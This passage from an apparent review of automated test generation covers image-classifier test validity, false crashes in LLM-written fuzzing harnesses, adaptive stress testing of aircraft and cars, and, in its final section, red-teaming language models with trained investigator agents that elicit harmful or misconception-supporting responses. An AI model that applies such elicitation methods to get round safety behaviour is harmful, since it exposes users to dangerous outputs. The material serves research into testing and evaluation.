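| Feature Perturbations | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

Most of the images were valid, but many no longer showed what they were supposed to. Multiplying the two percentages for each generator gives the share of house-number images that were both valid and still a 5. That share averaged only about a third, so a developer who took the reported failures at face value would have counted about three times too many. For Sinvad, the share was about 8%.

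DeepXplore changes an image's brightness or covers parts of it, and because nothing limited the total change, some images ended up almost entirely white or black. Riccio and Tonella suggest stopping the generator once an image reaches a maximum distance from the original. DLFuzz adds faint noise, which kept nearly all its images valid. But a generator that makes only faint changes stays close to the images it starts with, so it will miss failures on anything really new.

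Sinvad starts from a model that has learned to draw images from a list of numbers, and changes one number at a time without keeping the model's internal values within the range they had during training. On photographs, this sometimes produced a jumble of textures. On house numbers, the search scored well whenever the classifier answered anything but 5, which is easy to achieve by turning the 5 into another digit. Sinvad usually drew a convincing digit, but rarely a 5. One of its images was plainly a 1 to the assessors. If the classifier also read it as a 1, the test recorded a failure even though the classifier was right.

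Feature Perturbations also uses a model that generates images, but keeps the model's internal values within the training range. All 20 of its pizza images were valid and still showed pizza, but about half of its digits had turned into other digits. DeepJanus redraws a digit as an outline and bends the outline. This suited handwriting, but people often couldn't read its black-and-white house numbers.

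The study used only one digit and one food, with generators that are now at least five years old. Newer image models produce far more convincing pictures, which should reduce the number of meaningless images. But better pictures alone won't solve the problem with Sinvad's house numbers, which were already convincing.

### False crashes in software

Software testers have run searches like these for decades and call them fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records every crash. If the inputs enter through the program's normal interface, such as a file it opens, a crash usually indicates a real bug. But random files seldom reach functions deep inside a complex program. Testers therefore write harnesses, small programs that turn the fuzzer's random bytes into arguments and pass them directly to a chosen function. A harness may bypass the checks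 that normally protect that function from bad data.

Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, studied OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a Google system in which language models write the harnesses. Tests of 1,555 functions produced 4,835 crashes, and the system's own AI analysis marked 70% of them as false.

One harness tested a function in LibRaw, a library that reads camera files. The function is designed to take a complete image record, but the harness gave it a random number of random bytes, up to 2,048. When there were too few bytes, the function read past their end and crashed. If LibRaw always gives the function a complete record, no photograph can cause that crash.

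The researchers then added a second AI check to judge whether each remaining crash could happen in normal use of the program. It rejected about 61% of them. If both checks were always right, only about 12% of the original crashes would be real. But the researchers read 20 of the second check's analyses and considered only half of them reliable, so the true share could be quite different.

In *FuzzAgent*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their system with three earlier ones that use language models to write harnesses, and had people judge whether the crashes were genuine. The earlier systems reported 844 candidate bugs between them, after removing duplicates and crashes they recognised as false, but only 10 were genuine. The researchers' own system reported 128 candidates, of which 102 were genuine. A neutral team might find a smaller gap, since the researchers were comparing their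 own tool with its rivals. But researchers have also reported high rates of false crashes when they had no reason to exaggerate them. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) reports 43 false crashes and 15 true ones for its own system. In many of the false cases, the harness had called a function before the library was ready, or had freed memory that the library was still using.

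Such mistakes can be hard to spot. One harness for libaom, a video library, chose at random between two image formats but always set aside only enough memory for the smaller one. When it chose the larger format, the library read past the end of the image and crashed deep inside the video encoder. One of the earlier systems classified the crash as a bug in libaom.

False reports waste engineers' time even if engineers eventually recognise all of them. Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to check a candidate. The least accurate of the earlier systems produced 316 candidates, only one of which was a genuine bug, so finding that bug would take about 105 hours of checking. With Lyu and colleagues' system, each bug would take about 25 minutes. Amusuo and colleagues add that false reports make a project's maintainers less willing to trust later reports.

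### Rules that the software never promised to follow

A crash is easy to recognise as a failure because hardly any program is supposed to crash. Most harnesses check only for crashes. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,068 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and found that 81.1% did not check whether the function worked correctly. To catch a wrong answer, the tester has to specify what a right answer looks like, and that specification may be wrong.

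In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program searches for an input that breaks it. For example, sorting a list should not add or remove values. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write the rules. The researchers, three of whom were affiliated with Anthropic, ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation, worked out what each function was supposed to do, tested it and wrote 984 bug reports.

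Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports. They judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs, but thought only 16 of these (32% of the sample) were worth reporting to the maintainers. These figures are rough, because the reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the reports, and the 95% confidence interval for the 32% runs from 19% to 45%. The share worth reporting is probably lower among all 984 reports, since the sample came from the 80% that Claude had scored highest in a first check. Under a stricter scoring scheme, 17 of the 21 highest-scoring reports (81%) were valid and worth reporting.

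Some invalid reports came from reasonable rules that the software was never meant to follow. The agent assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday, and found that with the Julian calendar, in some years it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendars differ, but agreed that it was confusing. The agent also expected LookupDict, an object based on Python's standard dictionary, to behave like one, but a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it wasn't supposed to.

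The agent could not easily have learned this from the code, because the maintainers' intentions weren't written there. Lyu and colleagues had the same problem with a video library that ran out of memory. Its maintainers closed the report because the video format allows frames of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, and they expected frames that large to need a lot of memory. The shop has unwritten rules too. If its staff always accept late returns in January because so many purchases were Christmas presents, a test based on the published policy will report a failure whenever the assistant accepts one.

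### When an implausible failure exposes a real defect

Implausible failures can still sometimes reveal defects that ordinary inputs also trigger. Suppose the search sends the returns assistant 6,000 random symbols followed by "return the coat," and the assistant asks what the customer would like to return. An engineer finds that the software cuts off every message at 4,000 characters. No customer will send those symbols, but the customer who pastes in two long confirmation emails could lose the end of her message, where she changes her mind about the boots.

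Maaz and colleagues' agent found a defect like this in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud services. One function was supposed to split a collection of data into chunks, but it returned the first chunk over and over. Generated test data exposed the mistake, but any real collection too big for one chunk would have exposed it too.

It can also be hard to tell whether an input cannot occur. Amusuo and colleagues describe a function that crashes if it receives a single byte of data. Their AI check dismissed the crash because the program it examined always verifies the data before calling the function. But the function still has a bug, and another program could crash if it called the function without verifying the data first.

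*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested how often failures found with artificial inputs matter in practice. A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Occasionally it makes a mistake and, without warning, produces a program that does the wrong thing. Compiler fuzzers find such bugs by generating odd programs or rearranging existing ones. Engineers disagree about whether the bugs are worth fixing, since people may never write code like that.

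The researchers took 45 bugs that developers had already fixed in Clang/LLVM, a widely used compiler. Fuzzers had found 27 of them, and users had reported 10 after the compiler mistranslated their code. The other 8 came from a tool that checks mathematically whether the compiler's optimizations are correct. For each bug, the researchers compiled 309 real software packages, about 10 million lines of code, with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix. They checked whether the faulty part of the compiler ran, whether the fault seemed to take effect, and whether the two compiled versions of the package differed. If the versions differed, the researchers ran the package's own tests on both.

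| How the bug was found | Bugs | Faulty code ran | Fault may have taken effect | Compiled program differed | Package test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 27 | 27 | 22 | 12 | 1 |
| User reports | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mathematical checking | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Twelve of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs (44%) changed at least one real program, compared with 2 of the 10 user-reported bugs. With so few bugs, that difference could easily be chance, and two of the fuzzer-found bugs accounted for most of the affected packages. Still, there is no sign that bugs found with programs nobody would write were less likely to affect real programs than bugs that users had run into.

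But none of the bugs mattered very much. Most changed fewer than one in 1,000 of the functions in the compiled packages, and only two caused a package's tests to fail. In an extra experiment with the database program SQLite, one fuzzer-found bug made a test fail, but the compiler had mistranslated the test code, not the database. Of the other differences that the researchers examined by hand, many had no effect on what the program did, and the rest would cause trouble only in very specific circumstances. This may be because Clang/LLVM was already a mature compiler, whose users would have noticed the worst bugs early. The packages' own tests may also have missed some errors.

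The study supports the defence of implausible failures only for inputs that are odd but valid. The fuzzers were designed to produce valid programs, whose correct behaviour is determined by the rules of the language. Those programs are more like the return request in rhyming Latin than the random bytes that crashed LibRaw's function. The study also excluded any fuzzer-found bugs that developers had decided not to fix, which may have been the least important.

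There is some evidence that harnesses, too, can find defects that are reachable without them. Lyu and colleagues found 21 genuine bugs in libaom and could trigger seven of them through the library's own command-line tools. They used specially made files or commands. This is worrying if an attacker might send such a file, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary videos would cause the same failures.

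In conventional software, an engineer can usually trace a failure to a particular piece of code and work out which other inputs use it. This is how the shop's engineer would connect the random symbols to the customer's long message. Tracing is harder when the fault lies in what a language model has learned, because no particular line of code is responsible. The engineer can instead guess at the cause and test the guess on ordinary messages. If the assistant seems to have refunded the wrong order because the strange message repeated the word "kettle," the engineer could try a customer's message that mentions a kettle, the kettle's lid and the kettle's box. If the assistant also gets that refund wrong, the shop has found a failure that matters.

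## Constraining the input generator

The search that produced "kettle kettle REFUND" scored each message only by how badly the assistant handled it. Testers can keep a search closer to real use by forbidding some inputs, searching only among inputs that a trained model can produce, or lowering the scores of improbable inputs. These methods work better for order records, images and driving simulations than for free text, where plausibility is harder to express as rules or numbers.

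### Hard limits

A precondition is a rule that an input must satisfy for a test to count. The tester supplies the rules and a range for each field, and the generator returns records that satisfy all of them. To test the assistant's order lookup, the shop might require five dates to come in sequence: purchase, dispatch, delivery, return request and refund.

The simplest generator picks five dates at random and discards the record if they are out of sequence. Five different dates can be arranged in 120 ways, only one of which is in sequence, so it discards an average of 119 records out of 120. Three more independent rules that each pass one record in ten would leave one in 120,000. Sorting the five dates gives a usable record every time, with the same distribution as discarding. But over a year the average gap between neighbouring dates would be about two months, which is unrealistically long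 for a kettle order. Picking the order date and adding a realistic delay for each stage is better, though the shop then needs delivery records or a clerk's estimate to set the delays.

When many rules interact, testers can use a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) describes earlier methods that use a solver to build combinations of settings, so that no test puts a car in gear without a key in the ignition. A solver guarantees that a record is allowed, but not that it is typical. For example, if the only rule for five dates is that none can be earlier than the one before, the solver may put all five on the same day.

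A grammar is a set of rules for assembling text from parts. A grammar for confirmation emails might require a heading, an order number, one or more lines for items and a total. Every email it generates has the right structure, but a simple grammar can't make the total equal the sum of the prices, so the generator has to calculate the total separately. The grammar also won't produce an email that a customer cut in half while copying it on a phone, unless somebody adds a rule for incomplete emails.

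In a simulation, the input is often a signal, which is a value that changes over time, such as a pedestrian's acceleration. Falsification searches for signals that make a system break a formal requirement, for example that a car always stays at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian. After each run, the search calculates a robustness score. For this requirement, the score is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian during the run, minus 0.5 m. A negative score means the car broke the requirement, so the search keeps changing the signal to lower the score. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that falsification can handle much larger systems than mathematical proof can, but generally can't show that no failure exists.

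Bounds keep the signal physically possible. A limit of 1 m/s² in either direction stops the pedestrian from accelerating impossibly fast, but still lets her acceleration jump from one extreme to the other at every step. To prevent these jumps, testers can let the search choose a few points and draw a smooth curve through them. For a run of 50 steps with six numbers per step, using five points per signal would reduce the numbers to choose from 300 to 30. But the smooth curve would also exclude a pedestrian who stops suddenly halfway across the road.

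Bounds also make every input inside them equally acceptable. A search for the lowest robustness score may push many signals to their limits at once, because each push makes the failure worse. A single disturbance in its most extreme 5% is fairly ordinary, but ten independent disturbances would all be that extreme in only about one in 10 trillion runs.

### Searching inside a learned generator

Nobody can write down the rules that make a set of pixels a picture of the digit 5. A tester can instead search for inputs as Sinvad does, by changing the list of numbers that a trained model turns into a picture. Researchers call the set of possible lists the latent space.

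*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that only large changes to pixels affect a classifier's answer, and that these often change what the picture shows. Searching the latent space usually gives images more like the training data. The paper's method starts from one image, picks an "anchor" from another class, and moves towards it in the latent space. If the method moves from a 5 towards a 6, however, the picture stops being a 5 at some point, just as most of Sinvad's house numbers stopped showing their original digits. The method therefore also measures how close each new image stays to its starting point.

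Some generators have a setting that controls how unusual their pictures are. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied one called truncation, which pulls a list *w* towards the average list *w̄*:

*w*′ = *w̄* + *ψ*(*w* − *w̄*)

At *ψ* = 1 the list is unchanged, and as *ψ* falls the images become more alike. The researchers used the generator to find images near the point where a classifier changes its answer. For each setting, two assessors looked at 25 images that had changed the answer and decided whether each was still a valid example of its original class. The diversity figures are the average visual difference between accepted images.

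| *ψ* | Valid digits out of 25 | Diversity of digits | Valid photographs out of 25 | Diversity of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 | 0.194 | 13 | 0.424 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 16 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 17 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 16 | 0.338 |

Moderate truncation gave more valid digits but somewhat less variety. For photographs the gain was only a few images, and the table includes too few to show whether 0.6 is better than 0.5. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering *ψ* separately for each starting point, only as far as necessary. Compared with a fixed *ψ*, this found valid failures at a higher rate for digits (15 from 161 starting points, against 20 from 455 at 0.6) but at a lower rate for photographs (13 from 255, against 16 from 118 at 0.5).

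Newer methods use diffusion models, which begin with random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Testers may need a specially prepared dataset to steer such a model towards the images they want. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) proposes adapting the steering to each case, which avoids both the dataset and large-scale retraining. However, a diffusion model may still fail to draw a snowy street if its training images include none.

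### Rejecting what a model finds unlikely

A tester can also keep an ordinary generator and use a learned model to judge its output. The model can act as a filter at the end, or contribute to the score while the search is running. Dola compared the two with DeepXplore, the tool that changes an image's brightness or covers parts of it. The judge was a network that compresses an image and estimates how probable the original is given the compressed version. In the combined search, the score was

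failure score + *λ* × reconstruction probability,

where *λ* sets how much weight the judge gets. Both versions started from 200 images and changed each one up to 30 times. The table gives the number of inputs that the judge accepted and the time taken.

| Classifier | Filter only | Judge in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, smallest network | 1 in 104 min | 29 in 97 min |
| Handwriting, largest network | 29 in 47 min | 52 in 55 min |
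| House numbers, smallest network | 12 in 65 min | 17 in 97 min |
| House numbers, largest network | 53 in 131 min | 83 in 144 min |

Putting the judge in the score cut the time per accepted input from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes, averaged over eight classifiers and three runs, though it saved no time for the smallest house-number network. Discarding inputs after the search can waste a lot of work. For the smallest handwriting network, the filter rejected nearly every input that the search had found in almost two hours.

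These results count an input as valid if the judge accepts it, and the combined search was rewarded for producing inputs that the same judge accepts, so more accepted inputs may not mean more realistic ones. Dola set the threshold for handwriting by finding the value that best separated digits from pictures of clothes. A threshold chosen this way may not correctly separate an odd 7 from a meaningless one.

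Dola also tried a different kind of model as the judge, and the results changed considerably. The original judge rejected 9% to 20% of the house numbers from DLFuzz, the tool that adds faint noise, and the new one rejected more than 60%. The new judge also rejected all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, while people in Riccio and Tonella's study considered every handwritten digit from DLFuzz valid. The two studies used different images, but the contrast is a good reason to have people check a sample of what a filter rejects.

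### Covering rare combinations

A search for failures may keep returning to one corner of the latent space. Dola's CIT4DNN method spreads the tests out using combinatorial testing, which tries every combination of a few settings instead of every combination of all of them. It works as follows:

1. Train a generator whose latent numbers each follow a standard Gaussian, and divide the range of each number into intervals of equal probability.
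2. Build a list of tests in which every combination of, say, three intervals appears at least once.
3. Choose a point for each test at a required distance from the centre of the latent space, where greater distances give rarer images.
4. Have the generator turn each point into an image.

One of Dola's examples has nine latent numbers with 20 intervals each. Trying every combination would take 20⁹ tests, or 512 billion. There are only 672,000 combinations of three intervals, and each test covers 84 of them, so covering them all would take at least 8,000 tests, and that many might be enough.

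Points at the required distances can be very rare in random samples. In the same example, a generator that drew random points and discarded those outside Dola's target region would keep only about one in 10,000. CIT4DNN instead calculates a suitable point with a constraint solver.

The method covers every allowed combination of features by construction, but only features that the generator has learned. It also uses distance from the centre of the latent space to measure rarity, which is reliable only if that space closely matches the Gaussian. The new images have no labels, so Dola reports a failure when two classifiers disagree and misses cases where both make the same mistake, such as classifying a strange 7 as a 1.

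### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing lets the search try improbable inputs but charges for them. The tester supplies a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability model of the disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other drivers. The search returns a path, which is the sequence of disturbances and the states they lead to. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance and *s*ₜ the state at step *t*, the aim is to

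maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ being a failure.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward that a learning algorithm can maximise:

- At each step before the end, the reward is log *p*(*x* | *s*), so improbable disturbances cost more.
- If the run ends in failure, the reward is a fixed amount *R*.
- If it ends without a failure, the reward is −*d*, where *d* measures how far the run was from failing, such as the closest distance between two aircraft.

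Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the densities, so the path to failure with the highest total is the most likely one. The penalty *d* guides the search before it has found any failure.

Suppose a car's sensor has independent Gaussian noise at each of 10 steps. The probability density at a step is proportional to *e*^(−*z*²/2), where *z* is the noise in standard deviations, so the likeliest sequence has no noise at all. A collision that requires noise of 8 standard deviations at every step has a density of *e*^(−10 × 64/2) = *e*⁻³²⁰ relative to that sequence, or about 10⁻¹³⁹. A collision that requires 2 standard deviations at three of the steps, and none at the others, has a relative density of *e*^(−3 × 4/2) = *e*⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. A search that counted only collisions would score the two equally.

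The reward for a failure, *R*, has to outweigh the penalty for the noise needed to cause it. Suppose that *R* is 100 and the noiseless path misses the pedestrian by 50 units. Without the constant that all ten-step paths share, the noiseless path scores −50, the collision at 2 standard deviations scores 94, and the collision at 8 scores −220. If the collision at 8 were the only one possible, the search would return the noiseless path and the tester would see no failure.

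### Densities and probabilities

The figure of 0.0025 is the ratio of the densities of two exact paths, so it doesn't mean that the car crashes in 0.25% of runs. Any exact sequence of continuous noise has probability zero, so to get the probability of failure, the tester has to add up the density over all the paths that end in failure.

If the car crashes whenever the noise is above 2 standard deviations at three particular steps, the probability is 0.0228³, or about 1 in 85,000. If noise that high at any three of the ten steps is enough, the probability is about 1 in 800. The likeliest crash has a relative density of *e*⁻⁶ in both cases. This crash also has no noise at the other seven steps, which is unusual, because the densest point of a distribution needn't resemble a typical sample.

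Raw densities also depend on the units. With a standard deviation of 1, each step with zero noise multiplies a path's density by about 0.4. If the same noise is measured in units ten times as large, the standard deviation becomes 0.1 and each such step multiplies the density by about 4. Changing the units can therefore reverse the ranking of a short failure and a long one. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision between aircraft, which they describe as an unnormalised measure of likelihood.

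Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. The bound applies only to single paths, so many slightly less likely failures could together be common. It also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a local maximum instead.

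### How the search works

Lee and colleagues tested aircraft software that came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Their search could not read that state or choose disturbances directly, so it chose the random seed at each step, a number that determines what the simulator's random generator will produce. Repeating a sequence of seeds always leads back to the same situation. The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch is a seed:

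1. From the start, follow the branch with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). *Q* is the average total reward after taking that branch, *N* is the number of visits to the current point, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the branch, and *c* sets how strongly to favour neglected branches.
2. If a point has few branches for its number of visits, add a new one with a random seed. With Lee and colleagues' settings, a point visited 100 times has about 25 branches.
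3. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards, update the averages along the path, and remember the best run so far.

Random seeds produce disturbances only as often as they would naturally occur, so this search would practically never find the collision at 8 standard deviations. Noise that extreme occurs at a single step about once in 10¹⁵ draws.

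Other solvers train a neural network to choose the disturbances. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019), the network takes the starting conditions and its own previous disturbance, and produces a distribution for the next one. In the paper's simulation, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing from 26 to 44 m away, at 8 to 14 m/s. An earlier version needed a separate search for every starting condition, which would have meant 100,000 searches to cover ten values for each of the five starting variables. The new network can learn from the whole range of starting conditions.

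Koren and Kochenderfer replace log-density with the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. This can change which failure the search chooses. One disturbance of 8 standard deviations has a distance of 8, and eight disturbances of 2 standard deviations have a total distance of 16, so the search would choose the single large one. But the eight small ones are about nine million times as likely by the original measure, with a density of *e*⁻¹⁶ compared with *e*⁻³². Using half the square of each distance would restore the original ranking for Gaussian noise.

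### Near-collisions between aircraft

Adaptive stress testing was developed for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was building it to replace the older TCAS. Lee and colleagues let the search control how simulated pilots flew when they had no instructions to follow, using a statistical model learned from radar records of US airspace. The pilots obeyed every instruction, five seconds after the first one and three seconds after later ones. Lee and colleagues counted it as a failure when aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

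The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so the 18% is not an accident rate. In one failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft.

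The search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. In some of these failures, all three pilots received the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The systems coordinate in pairs, so each aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find defects that matter.

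Other failures depended on weaknesses in the model. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues thought this was even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that pilots get before any instruction. The search will report reckless flying too often if the model overestimates its probability. The results nevertheless contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted in September 2018.

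### Unavoidable and repeated failures

The most likely collision on the road may be one that the car can't prevent. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) searched for failures in a simulation of two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. They found 25, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. None of these failures was useful for improving the car, and 24 were repeats.

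To remove unavoidable collisions, Corso and colleagues used part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that define a proper response to danger. The rules give a minimum safe distance, which is about 9 m for a car travelling at 11.1 m/s with their braking limit and no reaction delay. If a pedestrian ahead comes within that distance, the car must brake at least as hard as the limit. If the pedestrian enters that distance from the side, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards her. The new reward counts a collision as a failure only if the car responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the run.

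The researchers tried this in a simpler simulation with one pedestrian. With the old reward, most collisions were not the car's fault. With the new one, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise led the car to drive straight into a pedestrian without stopping.

These rules apply only to what the car does once a collision is imminent. The search would therefore ignore a car that drove too fast past a parked van, as long as it braked fully once the pedestrian stepped out.

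Comparing two systems can help identify avoidable failures without such rules. If one system fails and another gets through nearly the same encounter safely, the failure was probably avoidable. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, rewarding the search when one failed and the other didn't. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. But this comparison misses any avoidable failure that both systems share.

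For repeated failures, Corso and colleagues replaced the fixed reward for failure with one that grows with the distance between the new path and those already found. They divided each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of matching segments. In the simulation with two cars and two pedestrians, this changed the 25 failures as follows:

| Failure | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
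|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian came too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Two cars came too close together | 0 | 6 |

The search now found two kinds of failure that might reveal faults in the cars, but the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues did not combine the two new rewards, leaving that for later work. The measure also compares the paths of people and cars rather than the type of failure, so it counts two collisions as very different if pedestrians walk into a stopped car from opposite sides. An unusual path now earns extra reward, so the search may no longer return the most likely failure.

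### Sampling failures in proportion to their probability

Even a perfect search for the most likely failure can mislead us about what usually goes wrong. Suppose a controller fails when a single Gaussian disturbance is above 3 standard deviations, or between −2.51 and −2.50. The density is about four times as high at −2.5 as at 3, so the search returns a value in the second range. But that range accounts for only about 11% of failures because it is so narrow.

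Some researchers therefore try to sample from the failure distribution, which contains only failures and keeps their relative probabilities. A perfect sampler would return disturbances above 3 about 89% of the time. The simplest method is to run the simulator on random inputs and keep the failures, but if one run in a million fails, collecting 1,000 failures takes about a billion runs.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model to generate disturbances for a given robustness score, adapting it step by step until it produces failures directly. On five test problems, with up to 1,200 numbers per path, the model's samples matched the true distribution better than those of the comparison methods.

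*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applied the idea to a car at a junction. It compared more than 1,000 failures per scenario generated by a diffusion model with failures from random simulation, and also tested the cross-entropy method, an older way of steering simulations towards rare events. The diffusion model scored 0.89 on a measure of how well the samples matched the true failures, and the cross-entropy method scored 0.64. The cross-entropy method produced too many unlikely failures, and in one scenario it missed two regions where failures were common.

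Diffusion models can miss whole kinds of failure too. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), the training data for a four-way junction was unbalanced, and the model missed collisions with cars from some of the roads. The researchers instead trained a separate model for each scenario. This works at a junction, where the roads are easy to list, but it helps less when the tester doesn't know which kinds of failure to separate.

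## Searching for ordinary prompts that make language models fail

Adaptive stress testing can penalize improbable sensor noise because a formula gives the probability of each disturbance. A language model can also assign a probability to a customer's message, but that probability is a poor guide to whether customers will send anything like it. An ordinary message of 30 words, each with a 1 in 20 chance of coming next, has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁹, so almost certainly no other customer will write exactly the same message, even if many send similar ones.

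The shop needs to know how many other messages cause the same failure. If the assistant refunds the wrong item whenever people change their minds halfway through, many customers will have the problem, though none will send the exact boots-and-coat message. But a search might instead return this: "My sister Ottilie, who has just moved above a bakery in Ghent, will take the boots, so please collect the coat." The sentence is fluent, and a clerk might well accept it as a real customer's message. If the assistant gets the return right when the bakery is changed to a florist, the failure depends on a detail so specific that no customer will ever trigger it.

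Some researchers search for single prompts and try to keep them natural, while others search for descriptions of a whole kind of prompt, so that a failure has to recur across different wordings.

### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained one language model, the investigator, to write prompts that make another model, the target, respond in a chosen way. The tester can specify the exact words of the response or describe it, for example as supporting a common misconception. For exact words, the training has three stages:

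1. Give the target many existing prompts and record its responses. Train the investigator to work backwards from each response to the prompt.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each wanted response, and train it to prefer the ones that make that response more likely.
3. Repeat the second stage, with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

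Without the third stage, the investigator often used just one trick, such as telling the target to repeat the desired words. The penalty in that stage led it to use other strategies, such as starting a famous quotation for the target to finish.

The overall aim is to maximise

success + *β*₁ × variety − *β*₂ × improbability.

Success is the average log-probability of the wanted response. Variety is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is higher when the investigator spreads its choices over more prompts. Improbability is the average of −log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability the target model assigns to the prompt *x*. This last term is meant to prevent gibberish, which earlier attack methods often produced.

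A small *β*₂ allows very peculiar sentences. Li and colleagues set it to 0.1 in one experiment. At that weight, if one prompt makes the wanted response ten times as likely as another prompt does, it can be 10 billion times less probable and still score equally well, other things being equal.

The researchers gave the investigator 25 attempts at each behaviour and scored the best one. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on all 50 harmful requests in a standard set. But these prompts were attacks, such as one that told the target to pretend to be a criminal mastermind. Training the investigator on real prompts from WildChat makes its wording more human, but those prompts include users' attempts to break the rules.

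The tests on common misconceptions are closer to ordinary use, and the investigator succeeded on them 85% of the time. One prompt, which somebody curious about bullfighting might easily ask, was about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target replied that the movement and colour of the cape stimulate the bull's instinct to charge, which supports the myth that red makes bulls angry. Another prompt was a first-person account of turning into a vampire. The target continued the story, which counted as endorsing the belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires, although most readers would call the response fiction.

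An investigator trained only to work backwards from responses succeeded on 82% of the misconceptions, and rewarding it for success added about three percentage points. The reward made the most difference on the harmful requests, where the prompts were least ordinary, raising success from 42% to at least 98%.

### Transluce's propensity bound

Transluce, a non-profit research lab with several of the same researchers, used a similar search to study how often rare behaviours occur. In June 2025 it published a measure called the propensity bound, which the profile of Transluce in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes as a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language. Transluce used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train agents that write realistic prompts. It tested these agents on open-weight models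 (which anyone can download), including versions of Llama and Qwen. Such searches have found models encouraging users to harm themselves, as Rahn, Qi and colleagues note in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (2026).

A search can give a lower bound on the overall failure rate because each failing prompt it finds accounts for part of that rate. Suppose a model of users' prompts gives one prompt a probability of 1 in a billion, and the target fails on it half the time. The target's failure rate on prompts drawn from that model is then at least 1 in 2 billion. If the search finds 1,000 different prompts like this, the rate is at least 1 in 2 million.

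Li and colleagues' formula rewards the same thing when both weights are 1. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a prompt and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the target gives the wanted response, then

log Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*) ≥ success + variety − improbability.

The left side is the logarithm of the overall rate. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, the right side is log 0.5 + log 1,000 − log 1,000,000,000, which equals log (1/2,000,000). A more varied set of prompts therefore raises the bound, and a failure that depends on one exact wording contributes almost nothing.

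A bound of this kind holds only for the assumed distribution of prompts. If the model of prompts assigns too high a probability to a phrase that people rarely use, the true failure rate may be below the bound.

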